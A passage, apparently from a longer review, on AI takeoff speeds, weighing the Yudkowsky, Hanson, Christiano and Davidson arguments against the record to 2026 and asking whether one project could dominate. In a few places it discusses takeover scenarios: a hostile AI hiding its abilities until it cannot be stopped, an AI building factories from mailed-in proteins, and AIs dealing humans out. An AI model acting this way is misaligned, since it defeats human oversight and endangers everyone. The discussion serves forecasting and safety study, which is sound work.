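Reinvestment alone doesn't produce an all-or-nothing result. The bond in Yudkowsky's example grows by the same percentage every year. In the earlier worked cases, a million-fold gain took under four years with a loop elasticity of 1.2 and fifty years with 0.8. People could observe and react to either, and growth could fall between them without returns following an exact law. The range of returns that allows gradual progress is narrow only if the AI completes each loop so quickly that any sustained growth is over in days. That is plausible for a program rewriting its own code in memory, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind, but much less plausible for a company that needs months to train each new model.

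The argument also assumes that the AI works alone. Yudkowsky compared a new AI to a baby. It would stall almost immediately if it had to improve itself, so its programmers help it until it can. A toy model shows how much it matters whether they keep helping after that. In the model, the AI's research output is measured relative to a human team's, and it doubles each time research advances by as much as the team alone would manage in a year.

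| AI's output compared with the team's | AI working alone | AI and team together |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 130 years | 3.2 years |
| From 10% to equal | 13 years | 2.5 years |
| From equal to ten times | 16 months | 10 months |
| From ten times to infinity | under 8 weeks | under 8 weeks |

The model leaves out bottlenecks and treats progress as continuous, so the last row is not a forecast. But an AI working alone behaves much as Yudkowsky described. If it starts at 1% of the team's output, it seems to make no progress for more than a century. If it starts at the team's level, it runs away in under a year and a half. When the team keeps working, that long period of apparent stagnation disappears. People see AI speed up research for more than five years before it matches the team, although the explosion at the end is just as sharp.

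How much warning people get depends on how much human progress it takes to double the AI's output. If it took a week's worth instead of a year's, the whole course with the team's help would take less than seven weeks. The main question is therefore how much ordinary research lies between an AI that helps a little and one that needs no help.

### Christiano's continuity argument

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for a gradual takeoff. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre systems will already have sped up research,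 so the great one will arrive in a world that is changing fast. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay in an online chat.

Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff relies partly on investors' incentives. If a company can raise some amount of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could radically transform the world, because it would have earned them enormous profits in those six months. Investors looking for such opportunities should fund systems that fill most of the gaps between weak and strong AI.

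Christiano also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that world output currently takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

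Human evolution poses a problem for Christiano's prediction of a gradual takeoff, because the step from chimpanzees to humans brought language, mathematics and spaceships in very little evolutionary time. He answered that natural selection wasn't optimizing for scientific or engineering ability, so it left untried some simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology, whereas AI companies actively look for such changes. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales leap overnight when it sets one up, but few real companies make that mistake.

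This answer weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because AI companies can only look for changes they can think of and have the resources to test. They may miss something as important as whatever separates people from chimpanzees.

### Yudkowsky's replies in 2021

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology usually exists first, but he questioned how much earlier it appears. He wrote that an almost critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier". AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might likewise come a month or an hour before AI that is great at it.

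Yudkowsky also denied that having 95% of a technology gives even 10% of its effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but can't travel even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These examples show that sudden jumps happen, but Yudkowsky chose them to show that, and Christiano could point to chess programs and ships, which improved gradually.

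Yudkowsky replied that a feedback loop with a multiplication factor of 0.999 has a vastly different outcome from one with a factor of 1.001. This is true after enough rounds, but as with Fermi's pile, the outcomes diverge quickly only if each round is short. Alexander adds that an AI keeps the improvements it has made, whereas a pile can lose neutrons. Any AI that can keep finding improvements is therefore critical in a sense, and how abruptly it takes off depends on how long each improvement takes.

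Christiano made a similar point in the live conversation. Researchers can measure how well AI advances AI research without human help. He argued that when AI takes over the research, it should be working at about the human pace, because a much faster AI would have taken over earlier. This argument works as long as AI's research ability rises in small steps. If one new model raised it from a tenth of the human team's output to ten times the team's output, AI would never go through a period of working at the human pace.

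Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction was that world output would stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world. Regulation and slow adoption hold back new technology, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes most of the time. An AI with hostile goals would also have a reason to hide its abilities until it could act without being stopped. AI's abilities could then grow smoothly while their visible effects arrived all at once.

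If this is right, Christiano could be right about the technology and his economic test could still fail. There would also be little to check beforehand. Alexander writes of the two men's forecasts that "these worlds look the same until you are dead".

### AlphaGo Zero and Soares's revision

Before Christiano's essay appeared, Yudkowsky had already questioned whether a sudden takeoff requires self-improvement. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It used a single neural network and four of Google's specialised chips, and it reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, observed that in two years Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level. Better and simpler designs had been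 enough to produce this jump. He wrote that most of his case in 2008 had been about self-improvement, but that Go showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view because it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had expected powerful AI to depend on knowledge and components that many contributors built up over time. He replied that one capable system with a simple design is little evidence about how complex a broadly capable one has to be. Go is also unusually easy to learn by self-play, because the rules are fixed and every game has a clear winner. Christiano pointed out that people had invested very little in Go programs before, which left big gains for the first serious effort. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that progress on a neglected, self-contained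 problem can be sudden, but AI research in 2026 is neither neglected nor self-contained.

The revised forecast still includes a sudden jump, but self-improvement no longer has to cause it. This makes the forecast harder to test, because a weak feedback loop would have counted against the 2008 argument but not against a jump caused by a better design.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied to critics who thought he had given self-improvement far too much attention. They argued that people had misread the purpose of the self-improvement argument. Around 2008, many people believed that AI could never greatly surpass humans, or that growth would continue as usual even once AI was doing the research, and self-improvement was a cautious argument that they were wrong. Soares and Bensinger still held the conclusion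 that mattered, that AI would leave people far behind, but they no longer expected a small, clean seed AI to be the likely route. They thought people might instead stumble into AI that could do drastic things before it had improved itself much, partly because a huge, messy network may be hard to redesign, even for the AI itself.

One commenter objected that this history was oversimplified, because Yudkowsky's institute had planned to build a seed AI and so self-improvement was more than a way to win an argument. The objection is fair, and Yudkowsky's essays from 2008 support it, since he treats the loop in them as the sharpest break with the past. Soares conceded in the discussion that he or Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as whatever humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. An argument that loops either die out or explode doesn't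 show that those other thresholds exist, so they need separate evidence.

### Davidson's rising share of automation

In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used two thresholds instead of one. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they made it a priority. He guessed that training the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms), but considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

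The estimate then develops in stages:

1. If people do all the research and effective compute grows about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.
2. A more careful model of human investment, with extra bottlenecks, raises this to about twelve years.
3. When AI also does a growing share of the research, the time falls to about five years.
4. When the uncertain inputs vary across thousands of possible combinations, the median is about three years. There is a one-in-ten chance of less than ten months and a one-in-ten chance of more than twelve years.

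AI's help more than halves the time between the second and third stages, but no single moment starts the takeoff, because each newly automated task makes the next a little quicker to reach. Davidson's best guess was that AI would then go from matching human professionals to greatly surpassing them in less than a year.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) argues that gradual progress can still be fast. It gives about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, even with no sudden jumps. If AI is safe and does what people want, the report forecasts that the share of tasks AI can do will rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, but that its use will take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95%. The report also gives a 15% chance that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it can disempower humanity. In that case,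 Yudkowsky would be right about the economy even though progress was continuous.

Davidson keeps the feedback loop and the possibility of a very short takeoff, but drops the claim that a loop must either fizzle or explode. His model can't show that Yudkowsky was wrong about jumps, because it assumes that abilities rise continuously with effective compute. Davidson adjusted his personal forecast by eye to allow for jumps. Some of his inputs are also dated. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles about once a year. If it triples each year instead, as more recent estimates suggest, the first stage shortens from eight years to roughly six.

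### Predictions and the record to late 2026

If self-improvement either flatlines or explodes, AI should contribute very little to AI research until shortly before takeoff. The record to late 2026 doesn't fit this. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, and researchers in a survey that METR cites estimated theirs at about twofold. METR urges great caution about both figures, but even a much smaller gain would mean that the loop had neither stalled nor run away. This counts against the 2008 argument but not against Yudkowsky's position in 2021, when he readily agreed that weaker systems would come first and denied only that they would give much warning.

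The way AI contributes also looks more like Christiano's forecast. Yudkowsky compared a person writing code to someone without a visual cortex trying to paint, and expected AI to have a natural sense for code that people lack. Christiano predicted in 2022 that AI would improve AI mostly by programming and running experiments much as people do, with plenty of trial and error. Coding agents work this way, using the same tools as human programmers, and they learned largely from code that people wrote.

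AI progress has sped up, but without a leap like the one in Go. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports a modest version of Yudkowsky's point about design, since a new kind of model changed the trend. It isn't evidence of a feedback loop, because people could have developed reasoning models without help from AI. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, recommends watching agentic coding in particular, because he thinks it matters most for starting such a loop.

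So far the economy fits Yudkowsky's expectation better, because world output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years. Christiano can reply that takeoff hasn't begun, but the sooner it comes, the less time there is for a four-year doubling beforehand. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world by 2028 is almost certainly predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if AI research speeds up smoothly.

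Davidson's model fits both halves of the record, because he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. He guessed that research would be 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. The estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic falls in that range. If other companies are in a similar position, takeoff as he defines it may be starting, with about three years left on his median forecast. That inference is shaky because it relies on one uncertain estimate and because AI might be much further ahead in research than in other work.

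The next few generations of models should be more informative. If they raise the speed-up from 1.7 to 2 and then to 3, those will be the intermediate stages that Christiano and Davidson expect. A single model that raised it from 2 to 20 would be much closer to what Yudkowsky predicted.

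## Judging whether one dominant system is needed, or would result

A takeoff could end with several AI systems of similar strength even if it lasts only weeks, or with a single company or government in charge even if it lasts decades. People often miss this because of a familiar story in which one AI improves itself in private, overtakes everyone else and then rules the world. The story combines two predictions, that the self-improvement loop has to run inside a single system and that it would leave a single system dominant. People who tell it usually also judge whether such dominance would be good or bad.

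The claim that recursive self-improvement needs a single dominant system and the claim that it would produce one each need their own evidence. For example, thousands of laboratories could improve AI together, and one government could then seize the results.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and can control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land.

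The definition doesn't mention AI. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could overthrow would all qualify. Bostrom also counts a moral code whose followers favour one another, if there are enough of them, and they can check on the rest well enough, to make joining in everyone's interest. A treaty could qualify too if it bound every state, covered enough of what states do and came with the means to stop anyone who broke it. Today's nuclear treaties fall far short, because states can refuse to sign them or withdraw.

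People could therefore create a singleton through diplomacy or conquest without any RSI. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, partly because human societies have already grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. A singleton could contain many groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine in charge might do little more than guarantee security in the background.

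Because the term is so broad, a prediction that AI will lead to a singleton means little without specifying which kind. But even a company whose AI is far ahead of every other isn't a singleton if a government can still shut it down.

### Yudkowsky's case for a loop in one place

Localisation is how much of the work that drives progress happens inside one project. Yudkowsky argued that a project can compound only the improvements it makes itself. A laboratory that makes 1% of the progress it relies on, as in the Engelbart example, can't speed up the other 99%. To get far ahead of the rest of the world, it has to do that work itself.

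Yudkowsky illustrated this by comparing a modern computer with a nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds things atom by atom. He guessed that if the computer were sent back to 1950 with all its software, even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because making more computers like it would take a whole industry of chip factories. A nanofactory that could copy itself from raw materials would not need such an industry, though its owner might still fail for other reasons.

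Yudkowsky then imagined the research being done in-house too, by engineers who were uploads (human minds copied into software) running at ten thousand times human speed. Fifty minutes would give them about a year to think. If one state found a way to make its uploads 50% faster and kept it secret for those fifty minutes, they would gain an extra half-year of work, and might find more speed-ups before anyone else had the first. In the real chip industry, a 50% improvement in the laboratory is usually reported and then forgotten, because using it means building a new factory.

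He meant this scenario to show that races become less stable as competitors take over more of their own supply and research, not to predict the future. He also described how the same technology could arrive without giving anyone a sudden advantage. Machines might first make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, while still needing one expensive chip from outside. By the time one country's machines could copy themselves completely, other countries would be close behind, and everyone would still have nuclear missiles. The AI companies of 2026 are partway along such a path, since they use their own AI to write code and run experiments but still depend on outside suppliers for chips.

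Yudkowsky added a reason why an AI's improvements would stay with it even if its owners wanted to trade them. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own internal concept of it, and neither can read the other's. The problem is worse if the AIs have different designs. Similarly, an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI that works differently. In 2008, AI programmers rarely bought knowledge that another program had learned, and instead gave their own program examples to learn from.

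### Hanson's case for trade

Hanson thought this repeated an old mistake. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he complained that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient space colonies, factories and AIs because they underestimate how much people depend on one another. Small isolated groups do get more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and the trading groups remain far ahead.

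He expected AI to start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on standards, as new technologies usually do. He thought researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about publishing papers than about building working systems, and that commercial developers would share far more. He also believed that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can build on one another's improvements.

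Hanson was largely right about sharing. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can also train their own models on the outputs, with text serving as the common language that Yudkowsky thought AIs would lack.

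Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on how hard it is to trade skills directly and on how general AIs would be. Companies have no routine way to move a skill from one model's parameters into a differently designed model. Yudkowsky also predicted that an AI able to do biology research at a human level could learn many other jobs, because research draws on many different abilities. The best models of 2026 are general in this way. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be forecasting a world of narrow specialists that can match a person only by trading with one another, and that world hasn't appeared.

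### Loops that run through many systems

Eric Drexler offered another alternative to the lone self-improving AI in a 2019 report on comprehensive AI services. Separate AI services can take over the tasks that make up AI development, such as designing, training and testing models, and better services then help people develop further services. The improvement is recursive, but no single agent has to redesign itself or have long-term goals.

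Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all work at Google, go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Language, writing and law let groups know and do things that no member could alone, and they expect AI to continue the pattern. In their account, an agent with a hard problem makes copies of itself, gives each a part of the work and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same. Intelligence would then grow like a city, through billions of people and far more AI agents working together.

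Part of their evidence comes from inside single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better partly because their written reasoning contains something like a debate, in which different points of view question and correct one another, and not only because they think for longer. Prompting for more of this debate improves the answers, and models learn to do it even when developers reward them only for accuracy.

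Yudkowsky argued the opposite in 2008. He pointed out that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them can't connect those papers the way one scientist who had read them all could. If dividing a mind made it work better, he argued, evolution would have given people four chimpanzee-sized brains instead of one larger one. The comparison is weaker for AI agents, because copies of one model can give each other complete records of their work and scientists can't. But Salvaggio pointed out that copies also tend to repeat one another's choices.

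Even if Evans and colleagues are right about how intelligence grows, many minds can still have one owner. A debate inside a reasoning model, for example, takes place on one company's chips. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade if it continued to rise tenfold a year. For every copy of a model that a company can run today, it could then run ten billion, so one company could control a "society" larger than humanity.

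The argument for social intelligence therefore counts against a single all-powerful mind but has little bearing on a single all-powerful organisation. The self-improvement loop clearly doesn't need to run inside one program, because AI companies already run a version of it through their staff, models and tools. It is less clear how much of the loop one company must contain before it can pull far ahead of its competitors.

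### Three kinds of technological race

A project that pulled far enough ahead would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought quotes his 2014 definition, which requires technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A company could have such an advantage and never use it, or a government could take it away before the company used it.

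Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give one project that option. He distinguished three kinds of technological landscape:

- **Smooth:** nobody can take everything, even if competitors keep all their discoveries secret.
- **Steep:** if competitors keep their discoveries secret, one of them pulls ahead and dominates through compound growth. If they share, even the leader contributes only a small part of total progress and can't dominate.
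- **With cliffs:** competitors may share everything up to some date, but the next discovery gives whoever makes it the option of taking over. Alternatively, progress is so hard to share that one competitor can leave the group, keep learning from what the others publish and still win.

He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs. Sharing prevents domination only on a steep landscape, so it matters which kind AI has. Through late 2026, AI's landscape has looked smooth or steep, since no discovery has put one company out of its rivals' reach. That is limited reassurance, because a cliff may not be visible until someone reaches it. The best general argument against cliffs is Christiano's point that a slightly weaker version of any powerful system usually comes first.

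Hanson found the predicted speed the hardest part to believe. On his reading, Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, which is far shorter than the usual lead of one team over another or the time rivals need to react. If the same change took two years, a rival six months behind could still compete. Hanson added that past jumps in economic growth had spread beyond where they began. He expected a jump caused by AI to be worldwide too, unless AIs had almost as much trouble learning from one another as chimpanzees have learning from people.

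### How expecting a winner can create one

Hanson also worried about the effect of talking this way. He described a "total tech war", in which each side believes the other will accept nothing less than complete victory. Each side then thinks it can't safely share technology, trade or tolerate dissent, and it puts every resource into growing or fighting. Such a war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Any new technology has winners and losers, so people can describe any of them as a war, and Hanson wanted an argument that AI was different.

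Yudkowsky replied that he was describing the technology, not recommending an attitude. If the technology allows one AI to gain a sudden, decisive lead, that is true whether or not anyone expects it. Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people has just gained such a lead. If trading is worth 10 units to it and taking over is worth 1,000, it will take over, however peacefully everyone else talks. Hanson answered that a person about to step on an ant may not think of it as a war, but would be in serious trouble if they had announced the plan and underestimated what the ant could do. Similarly, if AIs can't easily take over, a project that announces plans to build one that will could start a damaging conflict for nothing.

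Yudkowsky's reply works on a landscape with cliffs, because good intentions among competitors don't remove the option. Hanson's warning matters more on a steep landscape, because competitors who expect a war will stop sharing and so produce the outcome they feared. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, is an example of what worried him. It argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world, and that American laboratories need much better security, but it also warns that a tight race would force everyone to abandon caution. A country that believes all this has a good reason to stop sharing, which gives its rivals a good reason to stop too.

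Hanson suggested a remedy from the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers who lend to warring nations. A player whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker. AI projects could similarly buy shares in one another, so that each would profit if another won. This would reduce the fear of losing to a rival company, but it wouldn't help against an AI that ignored its shareholders.

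### What a three-month lead is worth

How much a lead matters depends on the growth curve. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one three months behind, and neither learns from the other. As in the earlier worked cases, the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months. The table gives the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the follower's.

| Months since the leader started | Loop elasticity 0.8 | Loop elasticity 1.0 | Loop elasticity 1.2 |
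|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 22 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 34 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 7.6 |
| 43 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 32 |

With an elasticity of 1.0, efficiency keeps doubling every six months, so it always grows by a factor of 1.4 in three months. With an elasticity of 0.8, growth slows and the three-month factor keeps shrinking.

With a value of 1.2, efficiency in the model goes to infinity after about 46 months, rising as the inverse fifth power of the time left. The ratio between the leader's efficiency and the follower's therefore grows even if the follower stays three months behind. When the leader has six months left and the follower nine, the leader is (9/6)^5, or about 7.6, times as efficient. When the leader has three months left and the follower six, the ratio is 2^5, or 32.

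This is why Ord expects RSI to widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The gap would widen even without self-sustaining acceleration. If both projects' doubling time fell from six months to two and stayed there, a three-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.4, and the gap would then stay at that factor. Ord's point about generation times also implies a limit on the gap. If efficiency at most doubles in each generation and each generation takes at least a month, a three-month lead can't put the leader ahead by more than a factor of eight.

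Copying reduces the ratios sharply. If the follower can reproduce each of the leader's advances after one month, it is in effect one month behind, so the 7.6 in the table falls to 2.2 and the 32 falls to 4.2.

The number of followers matters too. Imagine a leader with five equal rivals, all three months behind, where all six projects have the same number of chips. If the leader has 1.4 times as much AI labour as each rival, it has about 22% of the total, so its rivals could easily outdo it by working together. At a ratio of 7.6 it has 60%, and at 32 it has 86%. The rivals could therefore lose the ability to outdo the leader together within a few months.

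### From capability to power

An AI project that is 32 times as efficient as a rival can run 32 times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips, but that doesn't give it a similar advantage in soldiers, factories or allies. The rival would match its number of AI researchers if it had 32 times the chips.

Yudkowsky similarly argued that the owner of self-copying machines would still need weapons or some means of surveillance to govern anyone, and that designing those takes a lot of engineering. He was less cautious about AI. When Hanson said that an AI would find it hard to build the equipment for a takeover in secret if manufacturing was spread around the world, Yudkowsky replied that it could order a few proteins by mail and use them to make its own tiny factories. Hanson found it remarkable that a week-old AI would know enough to turn those proteins into an industry more powerful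 than the rest of the world's. They disagreed about how far superhuman design skill can make up for a lack of equipment, and no measure of AI capability settles that.

Several things tend to narrow a lead before anyone can use it:

- **Copying.** A rival can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. According to Forethought, when OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model, a single graph of how performance rose with thinking time made such models much easier to reproduce.
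- **Theft.** Spies and hackers can take research secrets, or a trained model itself.
- **Shared suppliers.** If competitors buy chips from the same makers, better chips help all of them. A supplier or its government can also refuse to sell to a leader it fears.
- **State action.** Carl Shulman, a researcher whose comments Hanson quoted in 2008, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would fail to nationalise a company in this position. Governments can also restrict exports, which narrows some leads and widens others, or threaten an attack.

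Secrets might get easier to keep as AI takes over research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply, because no human would know the important secrets and human spies couldn't join a company of AIs. The commenter also argued that a project far enough into recursive self-improvement would be much harder to hack, and thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

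This is a serious objection to relying on leaks, but a company that sells its AI's work lets customers and rivals study the results. To prevent that, it would have to sell nothing and give up the revenue that pays for chips. Rivals would also have AI to help them copy, even if that AI was somewhat weaker than the leader's.

### How far apart the leading projects are

By mid-2026, the gaps between projects were months long. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lead has changed repeatedly among the top American companies.

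Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closer still. According to Epoch AI, the best of them had been about four months, or eight index points, behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Under the conversion Cunningham and colleagues used, eight points correspond to roughly a 3.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

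These estimates depend on the method, because companies release models in steps. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 145 points in March and one that scores 151 in June, and a follower reaches 148 in October. The follower is seven months behind the weaker model and four months behind the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 recommends fitting a smooth line to each side's progress and measuring the distance between the lines.

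A bigger problem is that outsiders can test only the models that companies release. If companies keep their best research AI to themselves, as many of the interviewed researchers expected, one company could get far ahead internally while its public products stayed level with its competitors'.

On the public numbers, nobody is close to a decisive strategic advantage. If efficiency doubles every six months, even the seven-month gap between the United States and China amounts to only about a 2.2-fold difference in efficiency. The same gap would be a much larger lead if growth sped up. *AI 2027* starts its scenario with rivals three to nine months behind a fictional leading company, which is close to what Epoch AI measured. People who accept these gaps can still disagree about whether one project will dominate, because they disagree about how much growth will speed up.

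### Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest

A country might also dominate without attacking anyone, by growing until the rest of the world's economy was tiny in comparison. Forethought examined this possibility in 2025. If all economies grow by the same percentage each year, their relative sizes never change. But AI might let countries turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output. Larger economies would then grow faster, and a small lead would keep widening.

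In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one trading bloc has 60% of world output, another has 40%, and they don't interact. The larger bloc at first grows 1.5 times as fast. By the time the larger bloc's output becomes infinite in the model, the smaller bloc's output has only tripled. Infinite output isn't realistic, but the larger bloc would have almost all of world output long before that point.

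Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the countries producing the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output first, which the United States and its allies already have together. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share alone, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%.

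No country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leading country might accept that if its economy was doubling every few weeks, since it would soon recover, or it might threaten to stop trading to get a better deal.

Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover. AI labour is also most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside any one country. For instance, American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the leading country's government would have to block sales its own companies badly wanted to make.

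Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. It considers the outcome less likely for a single company than for a country, but still "strikingly plausible".

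An alliance that did this could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might prefer a rule against leaving anyone behind. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold the alliance together, and that a single country could forbid its regions to split off.

Space might make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's resources would be very hard to overtake. But unless a modest advantage on Earth were enough to claim nearly everything in space, the country that won the race for space would already have been dominant.

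These conclusions hold only if growth keeps speeding up for a long time across the whole economy, including physical work. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by much.

### Whether a singleton would be good or bad

Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". If many powers could attack one another, he argued, they would waste enormous resources on defence and race to use up the resources of space, and whatever copied itself fastest would come to dominate. He also argued that nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a distant star system. If no AI could pull ahead, he would have wanted uploads to create a central constitution under majority control, so he favoured some form of global order even without a fast takeoff. Bostrom lists similar benefits of a singleton, including an end to arms races.

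Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind, but he feared the war that creating one might require. He also thought competition could be more peaceful than Yudkowsky expected. He argued that people already cooperate on a huge scale through property rights and contracts, and that uploads would have a reason to respect human property, because attacking it would weaken the institutions that kept the peace between uploads.

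Part of this disagreement is about whether rivals would gamble on conquest. A group that cares only about its average expected winnings would value a 1% chance of owning the whole solar system as much as a guaranteed 1% share. Shulman thought that competition would favour such groups. Hanson replied that evolution can favour much more cautious ones, because a family line that keeps betting everything eventually loses everything. The gamble would make sense only if a group was confident that this was the last such conflict. Shulman answered that a fight over everything within reach might be the last one.

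Others mainly fear tyranny. When one state becomes cruel or stagnant, its people can flee, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries offer an example to follow. Bostrom points out that under a bad singleton there would be no outside world to provide these checks, and that good enough surveillance might let it last forever. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove that limit. Forethought describes a scenario in which a small group seizes power and uses obedient AIs to run the government and the economy.

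People who share this fear propose opposite policies. Situational Awareness argues that democracies should win the race so that dictators don't. Evans and colleagues want no single winner and propose building checks into the AI systems. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might review a government AI's risk assessments.

An even balance of power among AIs would not necessarily protect people. Yudkowsky argued that AIs might trade improvements freely with one another, while human brains could not install any of them. People would be like a country that could not receive investment or adopt new technology, and the AIs might make a deal that left people out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people could permanently lose their influence over the future by handing over one important decision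 after another, without a war, a coup or any single AI taking charge.
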